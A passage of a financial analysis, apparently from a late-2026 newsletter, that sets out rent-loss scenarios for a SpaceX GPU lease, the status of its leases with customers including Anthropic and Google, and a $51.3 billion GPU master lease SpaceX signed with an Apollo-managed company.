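How much of that SpaceX loses depends on the next customer. The table assumes the contract covers 150,000 GPUs, which sit idle for two months before any new customer takes them at a lower price. The 24% discount is the fall in B300 prices during the autumn, and $3 is SemiAnalysis's conservative August figure for neocloud rent.

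| What happens after 30 May 2027 | New monthly rent | Rent lost by November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| A new tenant pays the same fee at once | $1.11 billion | None |
| A new tenant pays 24% less | $0.84 billion | $9.7 billion |
| A new tenant pays $3 per GPU-hour | $0.33 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Nobody rents the machines | None | $33.3 billion |

Even the third case would not ruin SpaceX. If the cluster cost $9 billion to build, the first six months of rent would recover about $5.9 billion after running costs and interest. If a new tenant paid 24% less, SpaceX would recover the rest in about five months. At $3 an hour, that would take about a year and a half, and the machines would earn only a modest return afterward. SpaceX could also use the cluster for Grok, which would bring in no rent but would save it from buying more chips.

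If delivery were delayed and the customer paid half the fee during a two-month ramp but could still leave on the same date, SpaceX would collect only $5.6 billion before the exit.

### Where the contract stood in early December

By 5 December, neither SpaceX nor a customer had publicly confirmed that payments on the September contract had begun. SpaceX rarely comments on its leases between quarterly results, so the lack of confirmation is not a sign of trouble. It will also be hard to tell from SpaceX's fourth-quarter accounts whether payments began, because the accounts will combine one month of this contract with Google's first full fees and growing payments from Anthropic.

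By December, nobody had announced the cancellation of a large lease. Anthropic and Google could not have given notice yet, so the lack of an announcement is little evidence of their plans for 2027. The H200 cluster is the only reported reduction since October. It accounts for about 15% of the GPUs in Anthropic's June contract, and SpaceX hopes to have it available in early 2027, perhaps before Anthropic's first exit date in April. Either the cluster has its own shorter lease or the two companies agreed on an early return.

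SpaceX is the lessee in the largest new contract, a master lease it signed on 1 December with a company managed by an affiliate of Apollo, an investment firm. The company will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) describes the terms from SpaceX's filing of 4 December. SpaceX pays 15% of the price before the lessor buys each batch and the rest over nearly five years, at about 8.3% interest. To leave early, SpaceX has to pay the whole outstanding balance plus compensation.

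With every batch running, SpaceX would pay about $3.2 billion a quarter in the first year, almost as much as the September customer's full quarterly fee. SpaceX will owe that money whether or not it has customers for the machines. It expects the first batches in the first half of 2027, when Anthropic and Google will also be free to give notice of termination.
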